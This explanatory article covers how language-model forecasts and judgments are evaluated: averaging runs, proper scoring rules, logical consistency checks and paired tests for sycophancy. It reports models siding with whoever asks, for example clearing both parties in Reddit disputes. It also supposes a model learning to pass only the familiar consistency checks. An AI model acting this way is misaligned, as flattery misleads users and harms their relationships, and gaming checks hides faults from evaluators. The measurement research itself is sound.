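Averaging *n* independent runs removes, on average, a share 1 − 1/*n* of the spread, which is half with two runs, 80% with five and 90% with ten. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few runs. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a forecasting system built on language models, found that error on 1,610 prediction-market questions fell sharply between one run and five, and only a little more by 15.

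The size of the gain from averaging shows how much a model's runs disagree. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with news search on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error from 0.152 to 0.142, which raises the score from about 0.70 to 0.72 on the scale used here. By the identity, this implies that forecasts for the same question had a standard deviation of roughly ten percentage points across runs.

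*Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, reports that the average of a crowd's estimates is more accurate than an estimate picked at random, and sometimes beats nearly every individual. It adds that diversity in the crowd can make an average of probabilities less accurate. Suppose an event starts with even odds, and two forecasters with independent evidence each raise its chance to 80%. Their average is 80%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would give it a higher chance.

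### Wordings and users

Reports may also differ because of the context. Let *P_c* be the model's report in context *c*, let *Q_c* be the true chances of the answers there, and let *P̄* and *Q̄* be the averages over contexts. Compare this model with one that reports *P̄* in every context. Its expected Brier score is higher by

2 × average of (*P_c* − *P̄*) · (*Q_c* − *Q̄*) − average of ‖*P_c* − *P̄*‖²,

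where the dot means multiplying the differences answer by answer and adding up the products. The first part is twice the covariance between the reports and the truth, and the second is the variance of the reports.

If the context carries no information about the outcome, *Q_c* is the same in every context and the covariance is zero. Scoring each context separately then adds a penalty exactly equal to the variance of the model's reports. If a model gives an even-odds event a 95% chance when an optimist asks and a 5% chance when a pessimist asks, the added penalty is 0.405, summed over both outcomes.

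The same variation can improve the score when the correct answer depends on the context. Suppose two users ask whether it will rain tomorrow, and the true chance is 95% in one user's town and 5% in the other's. A model that reports these numbers has an expected score of 0.905, while one that tells both users 50% scores 0.50. The variance is again 0.405, but the covariance is also 0.405 and counts twice, so the model gains 0.405 instead of losing it. A tester who wants to penalize contradiction therefore needs contexts that don't affect the correct answer. A paraphrase that slightly changes the question is unsuitable. Paired-user tests, which change only who is asking, are suitable if the facts don't depend on the user's identity.

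When both sampling and wording vary, the total spread is the average spread within each wording plus the spread between the wordings' averages. For the model that always answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, the spread within each wording is 0 and the spread between the averages is 0.50.

*Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that averaging over paraphrases makes a benchmark result steadier. It also says that a doctor can't rely on a model that helps diagnose patients if its results vary from run to run, however accurate the model is. A steady average describes the model well, but it doesn't show whether the one answer a doctor receives is reliable.

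### What happens when training scores only the average

A developer can also train a model on either score. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods for groups of image classifiers whose predictions are averaged. In all eight comparisons on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, the averaged predictions were more accurate when the networks were trained separately than when the whole group was trained jointly on the error of the average. Five networks of one type reached 68.1% with separate training and 62.7% with joint training.

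Jeffares and colleagues trace the failure to what they call learner collusion. One network shifts its predictions up and another shifts them down, so the errors cancel in the average. The spread between their predictions grows without adding any information, and the gain on the training data doesn't carry over to new data.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the same choice on language models that reason before answering. The model writes a short rationale, and a program then reads the probability the model gives each answer option. The most probable option is taken as the model's answer, and its probability as the model's confidence. Since the rationale varies between runs, a model can give nearly all the probability to one option in one run and to a different option in the next.

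The paper's method, Post-Rationale Distribution Optimization, samples four rationales for each training question, computes the Brier score of the model's report after each one, and adjusts the model to raise the average of the four scores. A penalty keeps the rationales close to those of the original model. The paper mainly compares this method with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples an answer after each rationale and reinforces both if the answer is right. GRPO's expected reward is highest when the model is certain of the most likely answer.

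The main test used four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, very small by current standards, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. Both methods used the same training questions, the same number of updates and the same number of rationales per question. After training, the researchers rescaled every model's confidence to correct any general overconfidence. The models trained on each report still scored better, with Brier scores 0.068 to 0.080 higher and accuracy 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points higher.

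Before the rescaling, the models trained on correctness gave at least 99% confidence to between 60.6% and 68.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 0.3% to 1.2% for the new method. Rescaling reduced this overconfidence but hardly changed how the answers ranked by confidence, so it couldn't make the correctness-trained models good at recognizing their mistakes. If a model may skip questions but at most 20% of the answers it gives can be wrong, Qwen3-1.7B could answer 27.8% of the test after the new training and 0.5% after correctness training. Across the four models, the gain was between 12.3 and 38.2 percentage points.

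The confidence threshold behind these figures was chosen using the test answers, which wouldn't be possible in a real product. When Gao and colleagues instead chose thresholds on separate questions, with a statistical guarantee, they found a usable threshold in 10 of the 12 runs with the new method and in none of the 12 runs with correctness training.

Without its squared term, the Brier score becomes a linear score that is highest when a model is certain of the most likely answer. Models trained on this linear score ranked their errors worse than models trained on the full Brier score in three of four settings, and no better in the fourth. The benefit therefore seems to come from using a proper score, not just from having access to the probabilities.

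A second control kept the Brier score but applied it only to the average of the four reports. Gao and colleagues ran it on two Qwen3 models and two tasks, MMLU-Pro and a verification task in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a school math problem is right. The table shows how much higher the Brier score was when training had scored each report separately:

| Model and task | Gain for a single report | Gain for the average of four |
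|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, verification | 0.080 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, verification | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Training on the average produced more disagreement among the reports in all four settings, as the identity predicts. Single reports were clearly worse in three settings, and the difference in the fourth could be chance. The averages were also worse in all four, which the identity doesn't predict and Gao and colleagues didn't expect. This result is less certain, because variation between training runs could explain three of the four differences. But it matches what Jeffares and colleagues found for image classifiers and suggests training on the average may not help even someone who will use the average.

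Each question in these tasks has one right answer, so a perfect model would give that answer 100% probability under both kinds of training. The ideal results differ when the truth is a distribution. Gao and colleagues tested this case with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labeled each pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If 60 people choose one label and 40 another, a model trained on each answer alone should give those labels 60% and 40% every time. A model trained on the average of several answers can instead give the first label 100% in 60% of runs and the second label 100% in the other 40%.

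The results followed this pattern, with a spread among reports of 0.003 after training on each report and 0.224 after training on the average. Compared with training on the average, training on each report brought a single report closer to the human distribution by 0.395 in squared distance, and the average of 16 reports closer by 0.172. These gains differ by 0.223, close to the 0.221 difference in spread, as the identity requires. Rescaling the confidence shrank the gains to 0.050 and 0.034. The researchers had used these test items in an earlier version of the study, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new items would be.

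On the verification task, Qwen3-0.6B was 2.7 percentage points less accurate with this method than with correctness training, though its confidence was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The loss was 2.0 points with five training runs per method instead of three, and variation between runs could explain either figure. On a second set of math problems, the loss was 4.0 points and appeared in all five runs. The larger Qwen3 model lost no accuracy. The penalty on changing the rationales may have caused the small model's loss, since removing it in later experiments raised that model's accuracy by 3.8 points. All of these models chose from fixed options after short rationales, so the results may not hold for large models that write long answers.

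### Scoring what the user will see

Gao and colleagues conclude that training should score whatever the system will act on, and the same rule applies to testing. If each user receives one answer, the tester should score each answer alone and then average the scores. For plain answers scored as certain, the average Brier score is twice the single-answer accuracy minus 1, so it ranks models exactly as accuracy does.

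The obvious reply is that some products really do combine several answers, and their users never see the contradictions. The rule then requires the tester to score the combined answer. The ten questions show how much this matters. Here are the expected Brier scores for four kinds of product:

| What the user receives | Always "yes" | "Yes" 70% of the time | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
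| The majority vote of ten answers | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| The share of "yes" among ten answers | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| The share among unlimited answers | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The constant "yes" is the best model for the first two products and the worst for the other two. Voting doesn't help the matching model enough, because it turns the answers back into a single certain one and discards the information in a six-to-four split. A product that displays the split preserves that information, as does a model that replies "70% likely yes" every time, which needs only one run.

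The system in *AIA Forecaster* combines its runs, so its developers are right to score the combination. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a single forecast had a squared error of 0.1182 and the mean of ten had 0.1140. The complete system reached 0.1076. It adds a supervisor, a language model that searches for evidence to settle disagreements between the runs, and a correction that moves forecasts away from 50%. The 0.1076 therefore applies to users of the whole system, but not to someone who runs the underlying forecaster once. The way of combining also matters, because picking one forecast gives up the benefit of averaging. When a language model had to pick the best of the ten forecasts, the error was 0.1191, hardly better than the 0.1199 for a single forecast in that comparison.

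Scoring answers separately or combining them first can also change how much a training method seems to achieve. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events and drew five forecasts for each of 965 test questions. Training on the logarithmic score reduced the squared error by 0.0208 when they scored every forecast separately, but by 0.0161 when they scored the median of the five. The reduction was smaller for the median because training helped partly by reducing noise between runs, and taking a median removes some of that noise even without training. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisy forecaster may be acceptable to someone who can combine its forecasts, while a steadier one may suit people who act on each forecast directly.

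A tester who doesn't know how people will use a model can publish the score for the averaged answer, the score for single answers, and the number of runs in the average. Buyers can then see how much worse a single run scores. If a developer tests the average of ten runs but sells single runs, the published Brier score is better than a single run's by nine-tenths of the spread.

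## Logical consistency checks and bets with a guaranteed profit

All the scores so far compare a model's answers with the truth, so a tester can't use them on a question that nobody can answer yet. A consistency check works without an answer key because it tests whether several answers can all be true at once.

Suppose exactly one of four candidates will win an election. A tester asks a model about each candidate in a separate conversation, and the model gives each one a 40% chance. Any one of these forecasts could be sensible, but together they add up to 160%. If the model treats $0.40 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1, a trader can sell it a bet on each candidate. The trader collects $1.60, pays out $1 whoever wins, and keeps $0.60. If the forecasts were 20% each, the trader would buy all four bets for $0.80 and collect $1.

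Each question needs its own conversation because a model that sees its earlier answers can make later ones consistent with them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked GPT-OSS-120B for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a stock's next daily return falling in a certain range. The answers measurably contradicted one another in about half of 100 cases when each question had its own session, but the contradictions almost disappeared when one prompt contained all 14 questions.

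A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities unless they are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all. Andrews and Sarkar compute the largest profit a trader can guarantee when the bets' payouts add up to at most one dollar. This profit equals the largest change any forecast needs to reach the nearest coherent set. For the four candidates, the guaranteed profit is $0.60 / 4, or $0.15, and the nearest coherent forecast is 25% each, 15 points lower than the original forecasts.

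*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives real examples in which different language models estimated the chances of rival outcomes. Their probabilities for each party winning the 2026 election for governor of New York were 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. A system that sends related questions to different models can therefore contradict itself even if each model is consistent.

### Generating related questions

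Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into an automatic test with ten kinds of check. They began with 242 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as a question's negation or a combination of two questions.

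Most pairs of questions make odd combinations, such as asking about SpaceX's value on the condition that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. The researchers therefore had a language model rate 2,000 possible pairs for relevance and kept the best 200 for each check. They used another model call to reject questions that lacked the intended logical relation, such as a "negation" whose detailed rules weren't the exact opposite of the original's.

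Each forecaster then answered every question separately. The same method works for events far in the future, and Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028.

### The profit in a logarithmic market

If prices never changed, a trader who found a contradiction could repeat the same bets forever and make an unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which trading moves the price. A trader who moves the price of an event from *a* to *p* receives the change in the logarithmic score, which is ln(*p*/*a*) if the event happens and ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee in this market.

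For the negation check, let *a* be the forecaster's probability for an event and *b* its probability for the negation. The trader moves the first price to *p* and the second to 1 − *p*, so that they add up to 1. The total profit from both markets is

ln( *p*² / (*a*(1 − *b*)) ) if the event happens, and

ln( (1 − *p*)² / ((1 − *a*)*b*) ) if it doesn't.

Raising *p* increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. This happens when *p* is proportional to √(*a*(1 − *b*)) and 1 − *p* is proportional to √((1 − *a*)*b*). Substituting these values gives a guaranteed profit of

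−2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) ).

The sum inside the logarithm is 1 when *a* + *b* = 1 and smaller otherwise, so only a contradiction produces a profit.

| Probability of the event | Probability of its negation | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 |
| 89% | 1% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 10% | 1.02 |

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01, about the profit from forecasts of 50% and 60%. The forecasts in the second and third rows both add up to ten points away from 100%, but the third row gives a larger profit because the measure is more sensitive near certainty. For the four candidates, the trader moves each price from 0.40 to 0.25 and gains ln(0.25/0.40) + 3 × ln(0.75/0.60), or about 0.20, whoever wins.

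The measure is less useful for plain yes-or-no answers. If a model says "yes" to both a question and its negation, and the tester treats each "yes" as certain, the profit is infinite. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.5 for the same pair because it limits the size of the bets. A tester can also count the contradictory pairs.

### Which checks failed in 2024

The table shows results for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time. The last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass. *A*, *B* and *C* are events, and P is the forecaster's probability.

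| Check | Condition | Failures, market questions | Failures, news questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 | 58% | 52% | Passes |
| Paraphrase | P(*A*) = P(*A* reworded) | 56% | 53% | Passes |
| Consequence | P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*) if *A* implies *B* | 27% | 18% | Passes |
| And | P(*A* and *B*) is at most the smaller of P(*A*) and P(*B*), and at least P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1 | 24% | 23% | Passes |
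| Or | P(*A* or *B*) is at least the larger of P(*A*) and P(*B*), and at most P(*A*) + P(*B*) | 48% | 48% | Passes |
| And-or | P(*A*) + P(*B*) = P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* or *B*) | 65% | 57% | Passes |
| But | P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B* but not *A*) | 60% | 63% | Fails |
| Conditional | P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 41% | 66% | Fails |
| Double conditional | P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*) = P(*A* and *B* and *C*) | 30% | 54% | Fails |
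| Expected evidence | P(*A*) = P(*A* given *B*) × P(*B*) + P(*A* given not *B*) × P(not *B*) | 47% | 45% | Passes |

Failure rates were lowest for the "consequence" and "and" checks, which only require a probability to fall within a range. Most of the other checks require an exact equality, which is harder to satisfy.

Forecasters with larger violations also tended to be less accurate. Across all ten checks, the correlation between the arbitrage measure and squared error was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The highest correlations were 0.92 for the conditional check on market questions and 0.75 for the double conditional check on news questions. For the negation check, the correlation was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions, where forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few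 forecasters, and that better models may simply be better at both consistency and forecasting.

### Repairing contradictory forecasts

The trader's best prices are coherent, so a program can replace the original forecasts with them. If a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its negation, the repaired forecasts are 50% each. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on news questions. After four rounds of repairs based on negation, failures on the negation check fell from 43% to 9%. But failures on the "and" check rose from 20% to 65%, and squared error rose from 0.185 to 0.201. Repairs based on paraphrases or on the expected-evidence check reduced the error slightly, to about 0.175 and 0.173. Overall, the researchers found no reliable gain in accuracy.

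A contradiction between two forecasts doesn't show which one to change. Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one point and a 50% chance that the candidate wins by at least five. The second event implies the first, so at least one forecast is wrong. The smallest change that makes them consistent is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts, but if they are 40% and 30%, it replaces a correct first forecast with a wrong one.

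Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a group of related GPT-5.1 forecasts and revise them together. This reduced squared error by 9.3% and the three kinds of inconsistency they measured by 82–90%. Changing the forecasts only as much as needed to make them fully consistent reduced squared error by just 2.8%. Access to the reasoning seems to explain most of the difference, since the trained model reduced the error by only 2.7% without it. Training without a reward for consistency still reduced the error by 9.7%, but left much more inconsistency.

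Training a model to forecast accurately can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced Qwen3-8B's arbitrage measure by 15% across Paleka and colleagues' checks, although the model did worse on the negation check.

### Newer models and harder checks

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on the 14 stock-return questions. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Squared error varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Questions that linked two stocks or several days revealed more contradictions.

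Some recent models pass the simplest checks easily. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven models' probabilities for a set of rival possibilities usually added up to within two points of 100%. The models had more trouble with a check that resembles Paleka and colleagues' expected-evidence check. In one item, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. The tester asks for the probability of closure, the probability that one source is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful or careless. In the correct answer, the source is careful with probability 0.258, and closure has probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it isn't. The overall probability of closure must then be

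0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's answers came closest to satisfying this kind of equation, missing by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse on the hardest items, which combined several claims and described the sources' reliability only in words.

Results also depend on how the tester obtains the probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. When they were read from the model's first output token, their sum was off by 29 percentage points on average, and the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the sum was off by 12 points on average.

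### Separating noise from contradiction

Random variation between samples can make a forecaster fail a check. Suppose its probabilities for an event and its negation both average 50%, but each varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, about as much as GPT-5.1's forecasts did. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 14 points. In about 48% of tests, chance will put the sum more than ten points away from 100%, which is roughly the tolerance Paleka and colleagues used. A failure rate of 52% or 58%, like o1-mini's on negation, therefore doesn't show how much of the contradiction was systematic.

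Paleka and colleagues also use a second measure, which allows for noise. It treats each forecaster as if it had estimated probabilities by counting outcomes in 400 simulated worlds. But it makes the same allowance for every model, however noisy the model is.

Repeated draws solve this problem. For one pair of questions, let *d* be the amount by which the two probabilities miss 1, so that *d* = P(*A*) + P(not *A*) − 1. The tester asks both questions *n* times in separate conversations and computes the mean *d̄* and the variance *s*² of the *n* values. Noise raises the expected value of *d̄*² by *s*²/*n*, so an unbiased estimate of the squared systematic contradiction is

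*d̄*² − *s*²/*n*.

This estimate can be negative for a single pair, so the tester averages it over many pairs.

The matching model says "yes" 70% of the time to each of the ten questions it can't tell apart. If it says "yes" to their negations 30% of the time, it contradicts itself by giving the same answer to a question and its negation in 42% of pairs. Half of these contradictions are two "yes" answers and half are two "no" answers, so *d* is zero on average when "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. With ten draws, *d̄*² and *s*²/*n* both average 0.042, so the estimated systematic contradiction averages zero. For a model that says "yes" to every question and every negation, *d* is always 1 and its variance is zero, so the estimate is 1 regardless of the number of draws.

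Two users who each ask the matching model once can still receive contradictory answers. Averaging answers removes noise but not systematic contradiction.

Potash applies this correction with three wordings instead of repeated draws, so its noise estimate includes any effect of the wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average violation, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, which is about 6 percentage points near 50%. The persistent part of the violation was 0.11 for GLM, which could be chance, and 0.28 for Gemini, which probably wasn't. Averaging several answers should therefore help GLM more than Gemini, though the estimates come from only 83 cases.

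Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecasts show that one model can have both random and systematic inconsistencies. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared violation by 76% for negation but by only 21% for sets of three or more rival outcomes. If the runs were independent, noise caused about 85% of the negation violation and 24% of the violation for rival outcomes. Even averaged over unlimited runs, the probabilities of the rival outcomes would typically add up to about 41 points more or less than 100%. Faulty questions are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers checked 50 of these sets by hand and found no errors.

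Li, He and Li asked Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, every question twice. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should have added up to 100%, but the totals were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, about five times what its variation between repeats would produce. Its probabilities for three labels, exactly one of which applied, added up to 114% on average. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs hardly reduced its contradictions.

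### Consistent answers that are still wrong

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks without knowing anything. Checks with more than two outcomes can catch it, because giving each of the four candidates 50% makes the total 200%. Some versions of the negation check are even easier to pass. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) notes that a check penalizing only totals above 100% gives a perfect score to a model that rejects both a statement and its negation. The arbitrage measure also penalizes totals below 100%, as in the table's last row, where both forecasts are 10%.

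A confident forecaster can also be consistent and still wrong. A model that answers "yes" to each of the ten questions and "no" to each negation never contradicts itself, although it is wrong about three of them. A model that always answers "70%" to the question and "30%" to the negation has a better Brier score, but consistency checks can't distinguish the two models because they are equally consistent.

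Failing a check is more informative than passing one, because contradictory forecasts can't all be right. In Potash's tests, answers with large violations had about two to five times the error of nearly consistent ones. A tester can therefore flag doubtful answers without an answer key, but the check doesn't show how to correct them. The overall probability calculated from a model's answers to the smaller questions was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39–49% of cases.

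A model could also learn to recognize the checks. It can't see its answers from other conversations, but it could recognize the typical wording of a negation, work out its answer to the original question and subtract that from 100%. This would be a real improvement if the model did it for every related question, but a model trained on a few kinds of check might do it only for those. Similarly, the repairs to GPT-4o-mini reduced negation failures while other failures increased. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random, or having another model look for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself.

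A fixed set of prompts can also miss contradictions that appear only with certain users. Andrews and Sarkar added short personal remarks to their questions about stocks. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, and some remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user mentioned feeling optimistic about the stock or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such a remark could raise the forecasts for both an event and its opposite, making them add up to more than 100%.

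## Different answers for users on opposite sides

The optimistic remarks in the stock test gave the model information about the user but not about the stock. Language models also tend to side with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose two flatmates argue about an unpaid bill, and each asks the same assistant, in a separate conversation, who is at fault. If it blames the other flatmate both times, it has given contradictory answers, one of which may well be right. Both users are pleased, and neither knows what the other was told, like the investors who received opposite stock tips.

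Suppose two users ask each of the ten questions in the running example, one who believes the answer is "yes" and one who believes it is "no".

| How the model answers | Single-answer accuracy | Questions with at least one user answered correctly | Questions with both users answered correctly | Users who hear what they believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.70 | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Agrees with the user | 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

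Accuracy reveals the agreeable model here only because the tester gave each belief to one user. Real users are often right. If 80% of them believe the correct answer, a model that always agrees has an accuracy of 0.80 and beats the model that always answers "yes", although it adds nothing to what its users know.

Judging the tone of each conversation separately can catch open flattery, but it can't show whether a model contradicts itself when people on opposite sides of a dispute ask for advice. Willison (2026) quotes a study in which Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise matched the merit of the idea. It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. A calm, well-argued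 reply that backs the user may be a sound judgment, or the model may also back the other party when they ask, and the only way to find out is to compare the two replies.

### Telling the story from both sides

In a paired test, the tester writes up a conflict from each party's point of view, using the same facts, and gives the model the two versions in separate conversations. The score is the share of conflicts in which the model sides with the narrator both times.

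The tester has to count pairs, because the average rate of agreement leaves the answer open. Suppose a model backs the asker 90% of the time on each side. If its two replies are independent and the chance is the same in every conflict, it backs both parties in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs. Without those assumptions, the figure could be anything from 80% to 90%. The range is much wider for a model that backs the asker half of the time:

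| Model | Backs both | Backs exactly one | Backs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the same party, whoever asks | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each reply | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Backs both parties in half of the conflicts and blames both in the rest | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The coin flip shows that a model can back both sides without favoring askers. It blames both just as often. If *a* and *b* are the rates at which a model backs the askers on the two sides, then

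share backing both − share backing neither = *a* + *b* − 1.

This difference measures how far the model leans toward askers. It is zero for all three models in the table and 80 points for the model that backs each asker 90% of the time. The sum of the two shares measures how often the model contradicts itself. If testers publish both shares, readers can tell flattery from noise. Neither the difference nor the sum measures correctness, since a model that always backs the guilty party would score a perfect zero on both.

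### Moral conflicts from Reddit

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. In every chosen post, the consensus was that the poster was not at fault. GPT-4o then retold each story from the wrongdoer's point of view. Eleven models read the two versions separately and had to answer each with a label meaning "at fault" or "not at fault". A pair counted as sycophantic if the model judged both narrators not at fault.

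The models did this in 48% of pairs on average. They also wrote free replies to the same posts, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user's feelings or perspective and whether it accepted the user's framing of the situation. These are some of the rates at which a model did the same for both sides:

| Model | Cleared both | Validated both | Accepted both framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% | 44% | 59% |
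| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 47% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 69% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 64% | 80% |
| Average of 11 models | 48% | 60% | 76% |

Three annotators checked the judge on 450 replies, and it agreed with their majority at least 83% of the time on each kind of behavior. Still, the first column is the best evidence of contradiction. An assistant contradicts itself if it clears both flatmates of blame when one of them was at fault, but not if it tells both that their frustration is understandable.

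The comparison with people is weaker for the pairs than for the rest of the benchmark. On general advice questions, Cheng and colleagues had human answers to compare with, and people validated the asker 22% of the time, compared with 72% for the models. For the pairs, they state that people would endorse only one side, but the Reddit votes cover only the original posts. Someone who read only the wrongdoer's account might also find it convincing. A tester could get a human baseline by showing each version to different people and counting how often the majority clears both narrators.

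Another of their experiments casts doubt on whether the verdicts measure flattery. They rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama 3 8B, and it rose by one percentage point for Llama 3.3 70B. But in free replies, the share of pairs in which Llama 3.3 70B validated both sides fell from 57% to 4%. This validation seems to depend on the person concerned being in the conversation, while the verdicts may depend more on whose version of events the model reads.

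Some models may just prefer one label. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of the open model OLMo 3, trained only to predict text, cleared both sides in 98.6% of pairs because it gave nearly the same label to every post. An early version of another model, SmolLM3, also gave an almost constant label and cleared both sides in 0.1% of pairs. Neither figure shows whether the model sides with users. A tester can control for this by asking, in half of the prompts, whether the *other* person was at fault. A model that sides with the asker will then switch labels, unlike one that prefers a particular label.

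### The audit and newer models

Automatic rewriting can also remove details that affect the verdict. Wang's early 2026 project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the flipped posts and found that 52% had lost important details. If a flipped story leaves out the insult that started the quarrel, "not at fault" may be a fair verdict on both versions. Using only the pairs that kept their details lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

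Wang also tested DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 cleared both sides in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for DeepSeek V3. This suggests that reasoning may help, but comparing two models isn't enough to establish that, and the gap is only a little larger than the effect of removing bad pairs. Changing the prompt indicated that some of the sycophancy was real, particularly when the model was already uncertain. After reading R1's reasoning, Wang concluded that the two labels may hide different kinds of behavior.

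All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. A different test included models released in early 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages in which a fictional user makes a claim, and labeled in advance how well founded each claim was. They measured how often 14 models agreed with claims they should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

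Without any information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised it by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the presence of a profile can't explain the increase. The test covers only one side of each issue, so it doesn't measure how often a model would also agree with the opposite claim. But it does show that a user profile hardly affects some recent models.

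### Whether approval rewards siding with the user

People seem to like the answers that these tests penalize. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of the narrator's actions. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

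| Effect of the endorsing replies | First imagined-dispute study | Second imagined-dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the endorsing replies about 9–15% higher in quality. In the first study and the live chat, they reported more trust in the endorsing model and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but didn't weaken its effect on their judgment.

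The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each gap may come from the disapproving replies. They also measured people's intentions right after one exchange, not what they did later. Even so, the results suggest that each of the two flatmates might leave the conversation surer of being right, less ready to apologize, and inclined to rate the assistant highly.

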